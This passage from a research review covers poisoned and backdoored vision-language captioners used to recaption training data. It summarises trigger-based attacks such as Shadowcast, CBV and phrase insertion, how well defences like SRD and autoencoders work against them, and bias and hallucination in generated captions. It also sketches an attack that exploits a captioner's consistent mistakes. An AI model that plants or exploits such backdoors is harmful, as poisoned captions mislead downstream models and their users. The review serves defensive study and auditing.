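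The poisoning would also affect the word that replaces the concept. About 0.1% of the images in LAION-Aesthetic, or 600,000, are associated with dogs. If the captioner wrote "dog" in all of those false captions, roughly 28% of the pictures captioned as dogs would show something else, and an image generator might draw the wrong animal for some prompts about dogs.

If a poisoned captioner instead inserted a phrase, the rest of the caption could remain accurate. The downstream model would still learn what the concept looks like, but would also learn to associate the concept with the phrase. An attacker could use this to attach a slogan or a false claim to every picture of a type of product. Fully replacing the original captions using a sound captioner normally prevents this.

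Shen et al., Guo et al., Lin et al., and Xu, Yao et al. all measured what the poisoned VLM wrote, but none trained a downstream model on its captions. The closest evidence comes from Wu et al.'s work on adversarial mislabelling, where false captions written by a deceived captioner corrupted image generators about as effectively as captions the attacker supplied directly. A generator learns only from the finished image-caption pairs, so it should matter little whether a false caption came from an altered picture or from a fault in the captioner. To check this, researchers could caption a large set of photographs with a model that suppresses "cat", train a small generator or CLIP model on the result, and test it on cats.

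### Repairing a poisoned captioner

SRD, the defence by Xu, Liang and colleagues, tries to break the link between trigger and text by covering parts of the training pictures. The researchers had noticed that backdoored models give unusually high weight to the area around the trigger, and earlier work had found that CLIP models react strongly to red marks. They therefore trained a program by trial and error to place red squares on poisoned pictures. The program received a higher reward when the resulting caption had a higher value of

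score = ½ × (similarity to a clean model's caption) + ½ × (fluency compared with a clean model's caption)

After training the program, the researchers used it to mask the poisoned dataset and retrained the backdoored captioner on the masked pictures. On COCO, this reduced Shadowcast's success rate from 96.4% to 5.6%. They report that performance on clean pictures fell by no more than 10%.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. The SRD experiment started at 96.4%, but in their own captioning tests with Shadowcast, Guo and colleagues measured 56% to 58%, and Shen and colleagues measured 88.6% for LLaVA on COCO. The fall within the SRD experiment is therefore informative, but the 5.6% can't be compared with results for other attacks in other papers.

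SRD also needs a model without a backdoor, because its score relies on that model's captions. A developer may not have such a model, and one who did could often use it to caption the dataset instead. The method also requires the captioner's training data, which rarely comes with downloaded weights. A red square can cover a patch trigger, but it would have to hide much of the picture to cover a trigger such as a beach or a field of snow.

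Defences that alter the picture before captioning work well against fixed patches. Shen and colleagues passed pictures through an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The attacks with pixel triggers collapsed, but the concept trigger remained effective, because a rebuilt picture of a dog still shows a dog. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap between a fixed patch and their own triggers:

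| Defence | Fixed patch (BadNet) | Visible small picture | Faint noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Shrinking and padding the picture | 0% | 99.2% | 86.8% |
| Flipping the picture | 0% | 98.7% | 85.7% |
| Scale-up, a test for suspicious inputs | 0% | 100% | 93.5% |

The noise triggers were originally sensitive to such changes, so Lin and colleagues made the triggers robust to them in advance. A developer who used an unexpected transformation might therefore do better than the last column suggests.

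Attempts to find or remove backdoors in the model have had little success against the newer attacks. Neural Cleanse, a common approach, searches for a trigger for each possible output, which is practical for a classifier with a thousand classes but not for a captioner that can write any sentence. Guo and colleagues report that it failed to detect CBV. A method for reconstructing triggers in models that handle both images and text detected only about 30% of CBV's backdoors. Removing up to 10% of the model's neurons left the attack intact, while ordinary captions began to get worse.

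Lin and colleagues tried a detector that looks for abnormal internal states. They trained it on examples of fixed backdoors, and it recognised at most 7.5% of the samples from their own attack. They also adapted a method that retrains the image encoder to remove backdoors. It lowered the attack's success rate only from 92.0% to 89.3%, while the model's score on a test of questions about images fell from 60.5 to 57.2. This weak result is not surprising, because the method was designed for classifiers and the encoder had been frozen during the poisoning, so the backdoor was in the language part of the model.

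A developer can also look for signs of a backdoor in the finished captions, but a small sample is unlikely to reveal one. If a concept appears in 0.04% of images, the 1,520 images that Chandrasegaran and colleagues used to compare captioners would contain 0.6 pictures of it on average, and Li and colleagues' sample of 10,000 would contain four. Using CLIP to check that captions match their pictures should help when the captioner substitutes a very different object. It would help less when a phrase is added to an accurate description, as with Tao and colleagues' jailbreak prompts.

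Counting words across the whole dataset would be more sensitive. If "cat" appears in 240,000 lines of alt-text but in only 3,000 of the new captions, something is wrong with the captioner or its prompt. The same count would reveal an odd phrase that recurs with one kind of picture. Some words disappear for innocent reasons, as "Western Kingbird" did, so the developer would have to look at the pictures for each word whose count drops sharply. This check uses the alt-text only for comparison, so none of it has to enter the training captions.

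## Bias, error and trust when one model writes the captions

A captioner can put many false statements into a training set even if nobody has attacked the captioner. If it tends to invent background objects or leave out names, it does so for similar pictures across the whole dataset, and the downstream model learns those errors along with the facts.

### Invented details

Captioners often mention things that are not in the picture, which researchers call hallucination. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) compared human captions for COCO photographs with three kinds of enriched caption. ShareGPT4V, a method based on GPT-4V, produces long descriptions from the image. CapsFusion and FuseCap use ChatGPT to merge the original caption with the output of other vision models. The researchers fine-tuned a BLIP captioner on each set, then counted captions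 naming at least one absent object from a list of 80 common ones.

| Training captions | Average length in tokens | With an invented object, training captions | With an invented object, BLIP's captions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11 | 0% | 4.7% |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 40 | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 20.7% | 21.5% |

Longer captions offer more chances for a mistake, so the last row partly reflects length. In the ShareGPT4V captions, 5.7% of the individual objects named were absent from the photograph. Hirota and colleagues conclude that the trained models amplify the errors in their data. But BLIP also invented objects after training on human captions, so some of the increase probably comes from BLIP itself. It is clearer that training on worse captions produced a worse captioner, though the experiment did not include CLIP models or image generators.

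*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 captions from Recap-DataComp-1B, which Li and colleagues made with their LLaMA-3 captioner. GPT-4o split each caption into visual details and judged whether the picture supported them. Only 29.7% of the captions were free of invented details, and about a quarter of all details were false. The researchers work for Tencent and were promoting their own captions, which scored 77.9%, so an independent check with human judges would be useful.

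They also trained VLMs on 20 million pairs from each of several sources. The model trained on Recap-DataComp-1B described 33.8% of test pictures without inventing anything, compared with 68.4% for the model trained on alt-text. But the two training sets contained different images, and the gap disappeared after light fine-tuning on the same data (43.6% and 39.3%).

A better comparison is between the captioner Qwen2-VL-7B and a version that Tencent's researchers built from it to reduce invented details. VLMs trained on the original model's captions scored 65.1% before the light fine-tuning and 66.2% after it, while those trained on the new version's captions scored 73.9% and then 71.9%. About two-thirds of the difference remained, which suggests that later training does not fully remove a captioner's errors.

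### Omitted details and lost names

A missing detail in a caption seems to harm an image generator less than a false one. In *Precision or Recall?*, Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) took human descriptions of about 8,000 pictures, had a language model introduce errors into some of the sentences, and fine-tuned a generator on different mixtures of original and altered sentences. Generators trained on short, accurate captions followed prompts better than those trained on captions that contained roughly four times as much information but had errors introduced into every sentence.

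The pattern held for real captioners. BLIP2's captions contained about a third as much information as those from uform, a small VLM, but they were more accurate, and generators trained on them did better. LLaVA's captions were both accurate and fairly detailed, and they gave the best results, although LLaVA also judged accuracy. These findings favour cautious prompts, but the trade-off for security is that shorter captions are more likely to leave out a planted logo.

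The details that captioners omit are often names. Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-Training Multimodal Foundation Models*, counted the distinct people, places and things named in the captions of 17,500 images. The alt-text included more of them than any generated format. A CLIP model trained on alt-text classified 65.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 27.3% for one trained only on descriptive generated captions. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's image vectors, the scores were 78.3% and 75.7%. The second model could therefore distinguish the pictures almost as well, but was much worse at connecting them with class names. Lai and colleagues think the mismatch between long training captions and short test prompts explains part of the gap.

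Tencent's researchers found a similar loss when they tested their VLMs on 1,197 labelled pictures from 20 categories. The model trained on Recap-DataComp-1B scored 26.6 for landmarks and 10.2 for festivals, while the one trained on alt-text scored 36.8 and 26.7. Generated captions did better for clothing and tools, which a captioner can describe without knowing a proper name. The comparison is again imperfect because the image sets differ.

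### Gender and culture

Hirota and colleagues also checked how often captions described a woman as a man or the reverse. The rate was 2.5% for ShareGPT4V captions and 3.2% for FuseCap captions. BLIP made this mistake in 3.1% of its captions when trained on human captions, only slightly more often (3.4%) when trained on ShareGPT4V captions, and in 4.8% when trained on FuseCap captions.

The effect on what the captions mentioned was larger. For each type of object, the researchers calculated how often captions named it when it was present, separately for pictures of men and of women. The average gap between men and women was 7.0 points in the human captions and 24.9 in ShareGPT4V's. The BLIP model trained on ShareGPT4V had a gap of 30.5, compared with 7.8 for the one trained on human captions. For example, ShareGPT4V's captions were much more likely to name a handbag when it appeared in a picture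 of a man than in one of a woman. The dataset would therefore misrepresent who carries handbags even if every caption were true.

Cultural knowledge is uneven too. *CultureVLM* (2025) reports that VLMs do worse on African and Asian subjects than on Western ones. *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) cites earlier work that found the same for East Asian images. It also cites work in which models completed neutral descriptions with biased associations about women and minorities. A captioner with these weaknesses might name a Christmas market but describe Diwali as "people lighting candles". The training text for most pictures of the festival would then lack the word "Diwali".

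Such gaps can affect models that never generate text. *TextTeacher* (2026), which uses captions to help train image models, warns that a captioner's biases could pass through the text into the image model's internal representations, where they "may be difficult to detect and audit". This route is plausible, but the paper raises it as a caution, not as a measured result.

### Uniform phrasing

Each captioner also has its own way of describing pictures. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had four models caption 10,000 images and trained a classifier to identify which model had written each caption. It was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Claude-3.5-Sonnet often mentioned lighting, Gemini-1.5-Pro the camera angle, and Qwen3-VL the "central focus" and shallow depth of field. In a test with three of the models, the classifier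 was still right more than 95% of the time after another model had paraphrased the captions. The differences therefore lie partly in what each captioner mentions.

Much of the difference between captioners disappears when an image generator uses their captions as prompts. A classifier that saw only the generated pictures identified which of three captioners had written the prompt at most 50% of the time. But the generators had already finished training, so the test doesn't show what they would learn from millions of captions in one style.

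*ROVI* (2025), which introduces a recaptioned dataset, reports that its captioner added moods such as "a sense of disrepair and desolation" and statements about what was absent, such as "There are no visible human activities". A CLIP model trained on that last sentence might associate an empty street with human activity. *ROVI* used about half of its prompt to discourage speculation and the copying of visible text, and removed the negative statements after captioning.

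The choice of captioner also affects variety. Nguyen and colleagues counted 4.45 million distinct three-word sequences in a million captions from OpenCLIP-CoCa, a captioner trained on web data. After its developers fine-tuned it on COCO, the count fell to 1.81 million, a steeper fall than BLIP2's.

A captioner's style can change further if developers train new captioners on old captions. BLIP-2's training data included captions from BLIP. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, repeatedly fine-tuned BLIP-2 on its latest captions for 1,000 COCO images. The match between captions and images improved until the third round and then declined. By the tenth round, the captions used more varied words but were less fluent. Adding another model to the loop could make the results worse, unless that model had learned from human data and its weights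 stayed fixed. The dataset was tiny, and developers would normally add new data between rounds, so the results are more a warning about repeated reuse than a forecast.

### Shared and independent errors

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of western kingbirds from different websites. The website owners name the bird correctly in 700 captions and mislabel it in the other 300 as one of 30 other species, with ten captions for each. The correct name outnumbers each wrong one by 70 to 1, and a model trained on these pairs can still learn it.

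Now suppose that a captioner calls all 1,000 birds goldfinches. The correct name has gone, and adding another thousand kingbirds only adds another thousand mistakes. In a dataset of a billion images, these captions are 0.0001% of the total, so the captioner's overall accuracy looks almost unchanged. (The figures in both examples are invented.)

Statistics gives the general rule. If n captions have errors of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

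σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

When errors are independent, ρ is zero and the result shrinks toward zero as n grows, but when ρ is 0.1, the result never falls below a tenth of σ², however large the dataset. Model training is more complicated than taking an average, but repeated errors cause the same problem there.

This also weakens one of the arguments for full replacement, that a captioner's occasional mistakes let few poisons through. That argument depends on the mistakes being random. An attacker with access to the captioner could search for ordinary photographs that it always misdescribes and publish more like them. Compressing or purifying the pictures wouldn't help, because nobody has altered them. The attacker could plant only mistakes that the captioner already makes. The studies of adversarial mislabelling did not test this version of the attack.

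### Shared biases in alt-text

Web authors don't make independent errors either. They copy captions from one another, as with the 798 birthday-cake pictures that Huang and colleagues found, and they share prejudices. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a set of models to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in that dataset. In images whose alt-text contained any of 63 words related to crime, people labelled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as in the dataset overall, those labelled Black 51% more often, and those labelled male 57% more often. People labelled white or East Asian appeared 22% less often.

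The researchers also tested whether such patterns reappear in trained models. For each of about 2,000 words for jobs and social roles, they calculated the share of women in the matching pictures, leaving out pictures that showed both men and women. They compared this with the bias of a CLIP model toward the same word c:

d(c) = [average similarity of c to pictures of women − average similarity of c to pictures of men] ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

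A linear fit using the dataset figure explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% in two versions of Stable Diffusion. The result is a correlation, since nobody retrained the models on altered data, but it is strong evidence that a model's associations largely follow which words accompany which people.

Recaptioning may replace the web's associations with the captioner's, which might be an improvement. Girrbach and colleagues had the VLM InternVL3-8B describe each person in the dataset, and the descriptions contained few crime-related words and were mostly positive in tone. A captioner told to describe visible things is unlikely to mention crime. But it can still guess a profession or gender from clothing, and it will guess in the same way every time.

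Models can also acquire a bias that isn't in the captions. When Hu and colleagues repeatedly trained Stable Diffusion on its own pictures, with captions free of gendered words, the model drew more women for most occupations. Reducing the colour saturation of the pictures after each round reversed most of the shift. The captioner therefore doesn't always cause changes in a generator's bias.

### Who can change a caption

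Recaptioning shifts control of the captions from millions of page owners to the few people who build and run the captioner. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of attacks on image generators, lists compromised captioners as an indirect way to poison a generator's training data.

| | Alt-text | Generated captions |
|---|---|---|
| Who can alter a caption | Whoever controls the page | Whoever builds, supplies data for or runs the captioner, and anyone whose picture can mislead it |
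| How many captions one compromise reaches | Those on the attacker's pages | Every picture that sets off the fault, possibly in several datasets |
| Who can inspect it | Anyone with the dataset can read the captions | The same, but only people with access to the captioner can test how it behaves |
| How to undo it | Find and remove each false pair | Replace the captioner, write new captions and retrain the downstream models |

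The last row partly favours recaptioning. A developer who discovers a faulty captioner can use a sound one to replace all the captions, without having to identify every false one. Retraining the downstream models would usually cost far more than writing the new captions.

The developer also needs to have kept the images. Girrbach and colleagues could download only 90.7% of the LAION-400M pairs in September 2022, about a year after the dataset's release. A developer who had stored only links and captions could not have recaptioned almost a tenth of the dataset.

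### Public and private captioners

When a captioner's weights are public, outsiders can look for biases and backdoors, and other developers can reproduce the captions. Attackers can also test images on their own computers until one produces the caption they want. Wu and colleagues fooled captioners with public weights much more often than they fooled commercial services.

Lai and colleagues describe Apple's captioner, an example of the private approach. They blamed hallucination partly on synthetic fine-tuning data, so they started with a million human-annotated pairs and then added detailed descriptions by human experts. This should reduce the risk of inheriting another captioner's faults. But outsiders have to rely on Apple's account, and without the weights they can't search for a backdoor directly.

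Many private captioners are also modified versions of public ones. Tencent's researchers built theirs by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. An attacker could develop an attack on the public model and then use it against the private one. This would probably work in some cases, since much of the model is unchanged, but transfer from a public captioner to its fine-tuned version needs testing.

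A developer can publish captions without publishing the captioner. Tencent's researchers could measure the errors in Recap-DataComp-1B because Li and colleagues had released the captions. For datasets that many people will use, publishing both seems better, because one undetected fault could affect many models. The developer could keep a second model private and use it only to check the results, which would make it harder for attackers to rehearse without preventing outside audits.

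### Recording the model and the prompt

The simplest precaution is to record which model wrote each caption, with which prompt and settings. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, reported that BLIP2 chose each token from the 50 most likely, at a temperature of 0.75 (a setting that controls randomness), and wrote captions of 5 to 40 tokens. If someone later finds a fault in a captioner, developers can use the record to find the affected captions. Keeping a record doesn't prevent the fault. When the captioner chooses tokens at random, another run will also give different text unless the developer saved the random seed.

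A hash of the captioning model's weights can confirm that the developer ran the file the model's maker published. This check would detect a file that someone had swapped on a download site, but not a backdoor that the maker had trained into the model.

Tao, Shi and colleagues could almost perfectly identify which model wrote a caption, so a developer who downloads a recaptioned dataset could also test whether the stated captioner wrote the text. This might reveal inserted jailbreak prompts or large blocks of text from another model. It would be less likely to reveal a backdoored copy of the same captioner, and nobody appears to have tried the method for security.

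### Checking samples by hand

If reviewers find no fault in 1,000 random captions, they can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about 0.3% of the dataset (three divided by the sample size). In a dataset of a billion captions, up to about three million could still have the fault. Reviewers can learn more by sampling separately from each type of picture, such as 100 birds, 100 festivals and 100 people in uniform. They should also report errors for each group of people, as *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) does for men and women in captions from four models, including Qwen3-VL.

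Girrbach and colleagues compared their classifiers with two human reviewers on 648 images chosen to cover all their gender and ethnicity categories. The gender classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes inferred the gender of a mostly hidden person from clothing, where the reviewers chose "unclear". For ethnicity, agreement between the classifier and the reviewers averaged 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more (0.65), so human labels are not a reliable standard for such judgements. It may be better for the captioner to leave ethnicity out.

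### A second captioner

A second model can expose an error if it doesn't make the same one. Girrbach and colleagues had three VLMs label people's gender and kept mainly pictures on which all three agreed. A classifier trained on the result was 95% accurate on one outside dataset and 90% on another. This supports using agreement between models to clean labels, but the pictures were not poisoned. Wu and colleagues found that choosing among several captioners only partly helped against adversarial mislabelling.

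The two captioners should differ in their training data and image encoders as well as their makers. BLIP2 and OpenCLIP-CoCa come from different teams, but both were trained on LAION's web data, so they may share some of its errors.

A model can check the existing caption instead of writing a new one. *Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026) uses a detector to test whether each thing a caption names is in the image, then repairs captions that name something absent. The detector checks only things already in the caption, so a detection error may leave an invented object in place but can't add one. The repaired captions matched their images better. The experiment used generated images and measured quality, so it is not evidence about poisoned captions.

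### Disagreement with the alt-text

Besides comparing word counts across the whole dataset, a developer can compare the alt-text and the new caption for each image. *Sieve* (2023) converts both the generated caption and the alt-text into vectors with a sentence model e and calculates

agreement = similarity(e(g(x)), e(t))

In a test of data quality, the developers used this score to discard poorly matched pairs, and the remaining data produced better CLIP models. *VDC* (2023), which is closer to security, uses language models and VLMs to find labels that don't fit their pictures. Its developers report that it beat other methods at detecting both poisoned samples and ordinary labelling errors. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) sets a stricter test for CLIP backdoors by also measuring how safe and accurate a model is after training on the pairs that the detector keeps.

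All three look for bad pairs in the original data. To find a bad captioner, the developer would look at where its captions disagree with the originals. If a kingbird photo is captioned "basketball" on one website, the original caption is probably wrong. But if photos from 700 unrelated websites are captioned "western kingbird" and the captioner labels every one "goldfinch", the captioner is more likely to be wrong. This extension of the method is untested, and harmless differences in detail would produce many false alarms.

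The check also depends on most website owners being honest. An attacker who alters a picture of a statue so that the captioner describes a cat can also write alt-text about a cat, so the two texts will agree.
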